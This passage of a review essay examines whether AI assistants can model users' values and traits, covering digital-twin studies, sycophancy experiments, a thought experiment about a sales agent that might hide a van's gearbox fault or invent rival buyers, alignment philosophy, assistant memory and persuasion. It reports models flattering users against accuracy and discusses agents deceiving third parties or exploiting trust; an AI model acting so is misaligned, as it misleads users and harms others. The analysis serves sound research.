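In two of the datasets, assigning each person to one of eight shared descriptions worked about as well as writing a separate one for each person. This gives some support to Exosoul's idea of starting every user with a default profile, although the shared descriptions worked less well in the other two datasets. One of those two contains moral judgments, but its "raters" seem to be written statements of values, not people, so it is weak evidence about how well a description captures an individual's morality.

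The descriptions also came from the same kind of ratings they were used to predict. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study used 480 people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, migration and corruption. The people came from 12 countries. Fourteen language-model "experts" each summarised one area of a person's answers, and another model then filled in the survey as that person.

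The model was right 90.8% of the time when its profile included summaries of the answers it had to reproduce. An answer counted as right if it fell in the same range as the person's. When the researchers removed the summary of one area and asked about that area, accuracy fell to 57.4%. A simpler method that lists a person's survey answers as sentences scored 52.1%. The 90.8% mostly measures whether the summaries preserve what the person said. The test with a summary removed is closer to what Ruth's assistant would face with a new kind of choice.

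Even the lower figure may overstate how much the profiles help. Accuracy was higher in areas where people largely agree, such as ethical norms, and the comparison included no method that just guessed the most common answer in the person's country. Removing demographics from the profile lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 54.8%, so some of the accuracy came from demographics rather than the value summaries.

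In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) tried to predict only people's answers about personality. They used a person's answers to a 120-item Big Five questionnaire to steer a model's internal state, then had the model answer a 300-item version. On a five-point scale, the small Llama model's predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. GPT-4o did equally well when given examples of the person's answers. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, always choosing the middle would be off by 1.2 points on average.

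The steered model did much worse on the Dark Triad. Its average error for narcissism was 1.85 points, even though its profile included other answers about narcissism. That is close to 2 points, the largest error possible when always choosing the middle answer. GPT-4o's average error was 0.76, so the problem was with the steered model rather than with trait profiles in general.

### Simulated individuals

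Much of the optimism about predicting people comes from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer a standard American social survey as each person would. The model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them on a second occasion.

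Scaling accuracy in this way allows for people's own inconsistency, but it also makes the result look better. In a later study of about 2,000 simulated people, accuracy was 72% before scaling and 88% after, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy. To judge either the unscaled or the scaled figure, we need to know how accurate a model is without personal information.

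Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the later study to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring by algorithm. Each person had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. GPT-4.1 received these answers and responded to the new questions as the person's "digital twin".

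The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or .83. They calculated the correlation across people for each question. The last column again depends on the assumption that the distributions are bell curves.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation | Correct half |
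|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | .629 | .00 | 50% |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 | 55% |
| All the person's earlier answers | .748 | .20 | 56% |

Twins given the 500 answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation, but it was still low. A model given no information about the people had an accuracy of .734. If people's own retest accuracy on these questions were also about .82, dividing .734 by that figure would give about 90%. Park and colleagues' 85% is therefore impressive only if a model without the interviews would have done much worse on the same questions.

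Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, missing each by one point. Given their full answers, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each. If the model's answers to a question are consistently too high, a designer could use other people's real answers to correct them. Subtracting one point would make both predictions in this example exact, but the weak correlations suggest that such a correction would help much less in practice.

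The comparison may underestimate what a profile can do for an assistant, because most of the 500 questions had little to do with the new ones. On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full answers raised the correlation from .11 to .56. Correlations were also higher for personality and for helping others, but lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, which include many moral questions.

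Stronger models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, a DeepSeek model, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the earlier answers. The best overall result came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which raised the correlation only to .23. These models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better. A summary a tenth as long, with questionnaire scores in place of the individual answers, worked about as well as the full record. Compact trait and value scores therefore lost little here, but even the full record gave only a weak correlation.

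### Caricature in moral cases

A model that knows someone's traits or politics may answer as a typical member of a group, or as an exaggerated one. The digital twins showed signs of the first problem. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes in the studies. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers also responded more like twins given only the person's demographics than like the person. Some of that similarity is expected, because the same model produced both sets of answers. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so the people the model already represents best would get the most accurate profiles.

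The clearest evidence of exaggeration concerns political labels. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave several models moral foundations items and compared their answers with those of American liberals and conservatives. Asking a model to answer as a liberal brought it closer to real liberals, but asking it to answer as a conservative produced a poorer match with real conservatives.

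The researchers then added personal details that surveys associate with each group, which moved the models' answers further from the human data. On purity and authority, the models' answers differed significantly from those of every human group in the comparison. Details taken from a real person's answers might have a different effect.

The evidence on trait labels is less direct. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 500 invented personas, each labelled high or low on every Big Five trait and given an age, gender, country, social class and political ideology. The models judged 131 everyday conflicts in which human readers had disagreed about who was to blame. Ideology and personality changed the verdicts most. Models blamed the narrator more when given conscientious personas and less when given open or agreeable ones.

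These differences go in the same direction as some findings about people, but they may still be too large. To measure that, Liu and colleagues would have needed verdicts on the same conflicts from people with known trait scores. Labels alone can also cause exaggeration. If Ruth's conscientiousness is only slightly above average, an assistant that sees the label "high" and lectures her about broken promises is probably exaggerating the trait.

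### Serving the person

Zhu, Weng and colleagues also asked whether people prefer an assistant that matches their personality. Evaluators completed the 120-item questionnaire and then compared two sets of answers to 300 general prompts, without knowing which was which. One set came from an ordinary Llama 3 70B model and the other from a version steered towards the evaluator's traits. Evaluators preferred the matched assistant 38% of the time and the ordinary one 31% of the time, and the rest were ties.

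The matched assistant's lead is small. If each prompt produced one judgment, it won about 114 times and lost 93 times, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The researchers also built an assistant from each evaluator's inverted answers. It won 29% of the time and lost 38%, so people liked the matched assistant better than its opposite.

But the opposite of a person's profile is an unfair comparison. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious, so inverting their answers tends to produce a disagreeable and careless assistant, which almost anyone would dislike. In the same paper, steering a smaller model towards low conscientiousness made it slightly worse at arithmetic and reasoning. A fairer test would compare an assistant with Ruth's profile to one with a stranger's.

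Preferences between two answers also don't measure whether the advice was good, because people who are wrong sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people after they acted on the advice and record how often they reversed or regretted their decisions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this tendency in three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In one, Chatbot Arena, ordinary users vote for the better of two answers. Overall, the answer they preferred was more agreeable than the other 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. When the user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that an automated grader judged to be wrong, the gap grew from about 9 points to 23. In a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values,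 people responding to such claims chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often than the more agreeable one. An assistant that learns from its user's approval may therefore learn to flatter, depending on who judges its answers and how.

### Profiles and sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing the user makes a model more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary requests, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

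Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a student's full conversations, and with a "memory profile" that a language model had distilled from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
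| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the prompt, which instructed the model to personalise its answer when it received a profile. If so, the instruction may increase sycophancy more than the information in the profile does. GPT-4o labelled which answers were sycophantic, and its labels matched the majority of three human readers about 81% of the time.

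Jain and colleagues also had students rate a model's explanations of American policy on topics such as taxes and abortion. The explanations moved closer to a student's own political views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Researchers studying value expression would count this as a success, but Jain and colleagues treat it as possible sycophancy. Whether it is sycophancy depends on what the student wanted. Someone choosing a charity may want advice that reflects her values, but someone trying to understand a tax policy probably wants the arguments on both sides.

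Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a profile from that of a long prompt. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each making a claim that the model should question or correct. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the same user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

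These results show that the profile itself can cause a model to flatter its user, since the message stayed the same. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers designed each message to tempt the model into agreeing with that particular user, so the figures don't measure how often real assistants flatter real users.

Removing one trait from a profile may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were profile-specific, meaning that at most a quarter of the profiles triggered sycophancy on the same question. Most of the other cases occurred with a wide range of profiles. This seems to conflict with the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, where using a different user's profile had a weak effect, but they had written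 every message to suit one user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding a profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's selection rule would not reliably withhold it in those cases, because it leaves the profile out only when a request involves no values. If Ruth asks whether the airline's carbon projects work, the rule would probably label care for nature as relevant and have the model emphasise it, although her values have no bearing on whether the trees were planted.

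## Whether an AI system should act on what a profile shows

Ruth's values affect what she would do once she knew whether the carbon projects work. Even if a profile predicted her choice perfectly, designers would still have to decide whether her assistant should make the same choice, and that decision is harder when the profile is unflattering.

Suppose Victor is asking 7,000 euros for a van, and his only instruction to the AI agent negotiating for him is to get as close to that price as possible. A questionnaire accurately puts him in Exosoul's "opportunist" cluster, since he exploits people more readily than most. A buyer called Elena writes that she will lose a delivery contract unless she has a van by Monday. The gearbox slips on cold mornings, which she won't notice on an afternoon test drive, and a repair would cost 800 euros. The agent could hold the price because she is desperate,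 invent a rival buyer, or keep quiet about the gearbox. Local law forbids Victor to lie about the van's condition, but allows silence about faults and bluffs about other buyers.

### Traits, values and moral beliefs

Victor agreed with the statement that he tends to manipulate people to get his way. His Machiavellianism score would be the same whether he admitted this with pride or with shame. He hasn't asked his agent to manipulate Elena, just as someone who reports a quick temper hasn't asked an assistant to write angry emails.

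| Kind of entry | Example | What the agent can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Victor tends to manipulate people | A prediction of what he would do himself |
| Value | Wealth matters a great deal to him | A goal to pursue for him, but not the means |
| Moral belief | He thinks bluffing is fair in any negotiation | His view of right and wrong, which could be mistaken |

A prediction of what a person would do can be useful even if the agent doesn't do the same. If the agent plans to tell Elena about the gearbox and predicts that Victor will object, it can explain the plan to him first.

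In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely means to something else. If Victor manipulates buyers only for the money, manipulation is not one of his values in this sense. He should be just as happy with an agent that gets the same price honestly.

A moral belief applies to other people too. If Victor believes that bluffing is fair, he has to accept it from Elena's agent. If her agent's bluffing would outrage him, he wants to win but doesn't really hold the belief. Unlike a trait, a belief can be refuted, so his own agent could also give him reasons to think this one is wrong.

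The word "opportunist" hides these differences, because Exosoul's clustering combined traits such as narcissism with moral beliefs such as relativism.

### Six things an agent could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals that designers could give an AI system and raises a problem with each. The middle column shows how each goal applies to Victor.

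| The agent follows | What it might do for Victor | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Get 7,000 euros by any means | Literal obedience can produce results nobody wanted |
| Expressed intentions | Get a good price without landing him in court | People can intend harm or be misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | Bluff, because he bluffed in earlier sales | People's choices can harm themselves or others |
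| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well | Well-informed people can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | Protect what is objectively good for him, such as his reputation | Theft can be in someone's interest |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines it | Someone has to choose whose values count |

Gabriel favours the last option, moral principles, because they can combine the others. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle would leave Victor free to direct his agent unless doing so harmed someone else.

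A profile built from past choices records revealed preferences, and Gabriel sees no clear reason to give these authority. One of his objections, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, is that people with few opportunities learn to want less. This matters as much for modest users as for opportunists. If Ruth scores high on honesty-humility and has always accepted the first salary an employer offered, an agent that negotiated as she does would keep her underpaid.

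### Serving all users alike within the law

Supporters of neutral tools point out that reasonable people disagree about how to live. Gabriel draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everybody by evidence and reason alone. A company that built its own morality into an agent would therefore impose it on users who disagreed. Laws at least come from institutions that citizens can influence. Exosoul reflects a similar idea by limiting itself to soft ethics, which applies only after the user has complied with the law. Supporters could add that if an agent bargained less hard for "opportunists", it would punish them for answering honestly, and future users would learn to lie on the questionnaire.

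There are two ways to treat users alike: give everyone the same agent, or match each agent to its user's character. If everyone had the same agent, Victor's would ignore his label and bluff only if he told it to. If agents matched their users, whether Elena heard about a faulty gearbox would depend on the seller's questionnaires, which she has never seen. The argument from disagreement is about respecting people's views. Since a tendency to manipulate is not a view, the argument supports only giving everyone the same agent.

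### Values endorsed on reflection

Other people think that even an instruction has little authority unless the user would stand by it after thinking it over. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Victor may pressure buyers out of habit and feel bad about it a week later. On this view, the agent should conduct the sale in a way he would still endorse after that week. It could start by asking whether he wants it to invent another buyer.

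But Victor may reflect carefully and conclude that anyone who trusts a stranger's advertisement deserves what they get. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including hurting people. Kant and others have replied that some goals are irrational in themselves, but philosophers don't agree on which. If reflection alone gave values their authority, Victor's agent would have a better mandate to exploit Elena than when manipulation was only a habit. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) warns that instructions, intentions and preferences can be unethical, as well as misinformed or irrational.

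### The claims of other people

Elena has an interest in the sale too, although she is not the agent's user. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that designers should align an assistant with the standards of its role, not just with its user's preferences. They still see a use for preferences in narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against comfort and a system can learn that trade-off. Victor's agent could likewise learn how much money he would give up for a quick sale.

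Preferences are a weaker guide across a whole life, because they vary with context, change over time and depend on other people. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what the user wants and does not carry preferences from one context into another. It leaves truly hard choices to the user and lets the user's values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse to do the harm itself.

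They leave the detailed standards to negotiation among everyone affected. Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Gabriel also considers for AI, is one way to imagine the result. Behind the veil, people choose rules without knowing their own position, so here they would not know whether they will be buying or selling.

They would probably not let agents invent rival buyers. If every agent did, no buyer would believe a claim about a rival, and sellers who really had one would gain nothing by mentioning it. They would probably also want agents to disclose serious faults that a buyer can't detect. But they could let an agent conceal the lowest price its user would take, since buyers benefit from similar secrecy about the highest price they would pay. Refusing to lower the price because Elena is desperate is harder to judge. Both sides can profit from the other's urgency, but people with little money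 will be desperate more often.

These are guesses about a negotiation that has not taken place. Neutralists can object that, until it does, the company that builds the agent will make the guesses.

### Copying or correcting a rule of thumb

Victor also has rules of thumb. He accepts the first offer of at least 6,300 euros. Between similar offers, he picks the buyer who meets the most of three conditions: paying cash, collecting the same day and not haggling. He never mentions a fault unless asked. Whether an agent should copy such rules depends partly on who is right in a dispute between the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

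Sunstein thinks that moral heuristics usually work but misfire outside the cases that gave rise to them. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Sunstein (2010) says this happens when people treat a useful generalisation as a universal principle. For this reason, he argues in *Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) that we should test moral intuitions for coherence with our other judgments rather than treat them as fixed points. Rawls called this process the search for reflective equilibrium. Sunstein admits that it is hard to find moral errors that are both tempting and, on reflection, beyond dispute.

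Gigerenzer holds that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the environment where someone uses it. *Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) distinguishes small worlds, where people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, from large worlds, where they don't. People can calculate the best action only in a small world. Suppose Victor has an offer of 6,300 euros and expects the next one to be either 7,000 or 5,500. If the two are equally likely, waiting is worth 6,250 euros on average, so he should sell now. If the chance of 7,000 is 60%, waiting is worth 6,400 and he should hold out. Nobody knows which probability is right, so the calculation may be no better than his threshold.

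Gigerenzer also denies that we should approximate the full calculation as closely as we can. He cites the theory of the second-best, which says that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may not bring us closer to it. A heuristic can also be more accurate than a complex method. If Victor has sold only four vehicles, an agent that estimated a separate weight for each of his three considerations would mostly be fitting noise, and a simple count might choose better buyers. So an agent's greater computing power is not in itself a reason to replace a user's tallying.

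If Victor learned the rule "never volunteer a fault" by selling old phones, which buyers could test on the spot, Sunstein would say that he has carried it into a case it doesn't suit. Gigerenzer could agree that it fits the new environment badly. But fit depends on the goal, and silence about the gearbox may work very well if the goal is to make money. Gigerenzer's defence of heuristics therefore doesn't justify this one morally. Gigerenzer (2008) writes in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* that heuristics explain behaviour and "are not normative ideals".

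In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, Sunstein (2005) replies to Gigerenzer that moral heuristics exist and do lead to moral errors. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) adds that we can identify these errors without adopting a contentious moral view. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects that Sunstein has a theory of moral mistakes but no theory of the moral knowledge people apply when they judge correctly.

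Mikhail's objection matters for the thresholds in the kidney interviews. A participant who counts only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, is expressing a moral view, and software that gave weight to each child would overrule that participant. The five-year threshold for waiting time was based on a fact about survival on dialysis, so the software should suggest a new threshold if survival improves.

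*Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* offers a compromise in which simple rules approximate the pursuit of good consequences but have precisely defined exceptions. Victor's agent could keep his price threshold and his tally, but break his silence about faults that could leave a buyer stranded. Somebody still has to justify that exception on grounds other than Victor's past behaviour.

### From measured values to "ought"

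Victor also scores high on relativism, so he doubts that any moral rule holds for everyone. The score is evidence that he believes this, but it isn't evidence that relativism is true. Even if relativism is true, it doesn't imply that the agent should follow Victor's standards in a deal with Elena, who has her own.

Averaging over many users doesn't solve the problem. Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could all be mistaken. Suppose half of users think an agent should always bluff and half think it never should. An agent that followed the average would bluff in half of its negotiations, which no user wants. To conclude from users' views what an agent should do, we need a further premise, such as that it should do what most people approve of, and that premise is itself a moral claim.

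The best-known argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that each person's preferences, and those of whoever decides for the group, obey certain axioms of rational choice. He also assumed that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the decision-maker must prefer it too. It follows that the decision-maker should rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

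Each numbered *U* measures how much one person prefers an outcome, and each *w* is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal because a fair judge would imagine being equally likely to be anybody.

The "ought" depends on these assumptions, and questionnaire scores don't meet them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people sometimes can't compare two options at all, and that comparing strength of preference between people needs its own justification. Raw scores like Ruth's and Owen's can't provide that justification.

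The question users are asked also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but their answers would not show that they think the chatbot should do this, and would leave out the writers of those stories.

### Idealised judgment

Some philosophers would correct people's judgments before relying on them. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. They want an AI system to predict what the surgeon would have decided without ignorance, confusion or bias.

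They would first ask people which features of patients should and should not count, then fit a model to each person's choices in cases where the relevant features conflict. To correct for ignorance, they would vary how much information people get and measure how their answers change. To correct for confusion, they would compare the choices people make when patients are described by three, six or nine features. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race and wealth, which most participants in their surveys agreed should not matter.

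The surgeon would still decide, but would have a reason to think again if the prediction differed from her first judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the corrected judgment as evidence of what is right, but don't claim that it makes something right. They admit that bias can return through features such as postcodes, which correlate with race and wealth. It may also be hard to tell confusion from a sound response to context, and they have not tested all of these corrections. Critics fear that people who rely on such a system will lose the skill of judging for themselves, but the two consider this danger overblown.

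Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards oneself as a bias, which makes sense for a surgeon choosing between patients. But if Victor's agent removed all of his favouritism towards himself, it would give Elena's money as much weight as his and would no longer be negotiating for him. Impartial judgment is better suited to choosing the rules of negotiation, such as a ban on inventing buyers. Within those rules, the agent can take Victor's side.

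### The artificial moral advisor

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that takes a person's principles, gathers the relevant facts and recommends what best fits those principles. Someone who cares about animals might ask it for a restaurant, and the recommendation would mean that they ought to go there if they hold those principles. Because every recommendation is conditional in this way, the advisor can help people with very different values without claiming that any of those values are right.

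The obvious objection to an AI adviser that follows its user's values is that it would help a psychopath as readily as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu would add moral filters, chosen with the help of experts, to stop it from giving advice such as to kill or steal. They argue that the filters don't require a belief in objective morality, because liberal societies already enforce basic rules on people who reject them, and that relativism doesn't imply that all moral systems are equally good. But filters this coarse would allow everything Victor's agent is considering, and finer ones would bring back the dispute about whose values to build in.

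Their other reply is that surprising advice can make people reconsider their principles. If the advisor tells a utilitarian to give away half her income, she might settle on a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. Victor might say that everyone should look after themselves, then read the advice to hide the gearbox from Elena and realise that he doesn't believe his own principle. But he would have to notice the conflict, and many people in the choice blindness experiment defended opinions they had never expressed.

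An advisor that says "if these are your principles" lets the user accept or reject those principles before anything happens. An agent that negotiates without consulting him acts as if he had already accepted them. A profile may therefore be good enough for giving advice but not for acting on the user's behalf.

### When a user's judgment changes

Suppose Victor approves of not mentioning the gearbox on Monday, but on Thursday he tells a friend, in a message the agent can read, that he would never hide a fault. Elena is ready to pay on Friday. Since about half of people's ratings of a dilemma can change within a week, the agent can't assume that he has really changed his mind.

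When a person's answer changes, the reason for the change affects which answer the agent should follow. If Victor has learned that a slipping gearbox can fail on a motorway, his later answer is better informed and the agent should follow it. If he wrote the later answer to impress his friend, it may be no better than the earlier one. An earlier answer can also take priority, for example when someone has calmly asked an assistant to ignore whatever they order late at night.

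Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that informed preferences can deal with changes that come from learning, but not with a real change in values, after which a person may be no better informed than before. A system that always tries to satisfy current preferences might also change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Averaging preferences over a person's life would require weighting their past, present and future selves, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

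Asking is usually best, and here the agent could do it in one message: "On Monday you wanted me to say nothing about the gearbox. Is that still what you want?" If Victor doesn't reply, the agent can tell Elena that the sale needs his confirmation, which keeps both options open for a day. It can't wait much longer, because she needs the van by Monday. At that point, other people's interests matter more than the order in which Victor gave his answers. Elena could lose the contract if the agent says nothing, and telling her would probably cost Victor about the price of the repair.

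## Consent, persuasion and the law

Victor's agent could compare what he approved on Monday with what he told his friend on Thursday because it had stored the approval and could read his messages. The main commercial assistants now also store what people said in earlier conversations, and some can read users' email and files.

### What assistants remember

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's memory may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. In 2025 the company introduced a background process that combines information from many conversations, and in 2026 it released a more capable version. The process keeps its notes current, so a note about a July trip to Singapore is changed to the past tense after the trip. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version, says the process also uses implicit preferences.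 For example, the assistant should suggest nearby places to a user who lives near San Francisco.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves short entries by topic during a conversation. Google's assistant, Gemini, uses past chats to generate what the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalized insights". The three companies describe remembering facts, plans and preferences, not scoring traits or values. The table compares their rules.

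| Assistant | Sensitive information | What users can review | If the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Can appear in memory if the user shared it | A summary that may leave out details | Saved memories from the chat remain |
| Claude | Not stored unless the user opts in | A list of topics, each open to editing | Memories from the chat remain |
| Gemini | May shape answers if the user shared it | Past chats and saved instructions | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |

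Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health, religious beliefs and politics among the sensitive topics. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something about one of these topics. Claude never saves criminal history or immigration status, even on request. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes a detail less likely to come up but leaves the original source in place.

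Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could not opt out and that the plan did not cover the EU or the UK. Meta (2025) promises not to base advertisements on conversations about topics such as health, political views and philosophical beliefs, but personality is not on its list. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats for advertising and would announce any change.

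*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had donated their data. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of these memories. About half (52%) contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 7% contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive. GPT-4o labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories 74% of the time. Most of the memories (84%) came directly from what users had said rather than from ChatGPT's inferences. The study predates the 2026 system, which may infer more.

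*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella's informal analysis of 12,112 memories from 766 users, found that about 65% of the memories were mundane. But more than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as children, colleagues or former partners. If Victor discusses the sale with an assistant that stores memories, it could record Elena's name and her money troubles without her knowledge.

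### What people accept

In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2022) asked a representative sample of 446 people in the UK how acceptable it would be for AI to measure various traits.

| Kind of trait | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, such as depression | 49% | 23% |
| Moral, such as bravery or sexism | 40% | 26% |
| Other personality, such as leadership | 34% | 30% |

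(A figure caption in the same paper gives 44% instead of 40%.) People who expected AI to measure a trait well were more likely to accept its use for that. The question did not mention a purpose, and the researchers were mainly interested in scores that other people would see. Someone who objects to an employer using their moral score might accept a score that only their own travel assistant uses.

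Purcell and Bonnefon then looked at why people expect AI to get them wrong. They sorted about 1,000 Americans into 16 moral profiles, using high or low scores on care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and showed them a chart of how common the profiles were in a sample of 131,015 people. Participants guessed which bar was theirs. In the first of two studies, 88% chose a bar that was too low, underestimating how common their profile was. In the second study, participants earned money for accurate guesses, and the results were similar.

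People probably feel less special than the 88% figure suggests. Most people belong to the more common profiles, and someone in the most common one can't guess too high, so even random guesses would usually be too low. A further study of 506 people provides more direct evidence. Participants tended to think AI would be worse at scoring unusual profiles, and those who thought so most strongly also expected it to be worse at scoring their own profile.

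Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people may keep resisting moral scores even if the scores become accurate. Some of that resistance is reasonable on present evidence, since value ratings based on a month of chat in the VAPT study agreed only modestly with people's own ratings.

### How much a profile adds to persuasion

A company that knows what Ruth cares about could also use it to sell her things. Sandra Matz and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 2017. They matched Facebook advertisements to people's extraversion or openness, which they inferred from Likes. Matched advertisements led to as many as 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. But purchases were rare, and the 3.1 million people reached by the largest campaign made only 390 purchases. Facebook's software also decided who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than the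 advertisement they saw.

According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with messages written by a language model and matched to participants' psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to personality or values can do better than generic ones, but that other large studies have found little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

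Two of the most quoted estimates of how much personalisation helps AI persuade people seem to conflict. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4, given facts such as its opponent's age and politics, had 81.7% higher odds of increasing the opponent's agreement, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and that no method of personalisation added more than one point.

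The 81.7% figure comes from comparing a personalised GPT-4 with human debaters who knew nothing about their opponents, so it combines the effect of the personal facts with GPT-4's general skill. The 0.43 figure comes from comparing AI systems with and without personal information, which is the right comparison for judging what a profile adds. If an ordinary conversation moved people by 10 points, a personalised one would move them by about 10.4. Personalisation had a small effect in this 77,000-participant experiment, although *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls it ineffective.

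Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models demographic facts or people's initial opinions, not trait or value profiles. In the closest test of traits in politics, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that advertisements matched to personality were more persuasive, but that the effect on each person was small. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the most persuasive methods also tended to put more information into each message. On this evidence, a persuader would gain more from a better supply of arguments than from Ruth's Big Five scores.

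Critics who warn of "weaponized empathy" fear that, over a longer relationship, an assistant could learn what frightens or comforts its user, respond with apparent care, and then use the trust it gains for somebody else's benefit. Ruth might ignore an advertisement for carbon projects but listen to an assistant that remembers how guilty she felt after her last flight.

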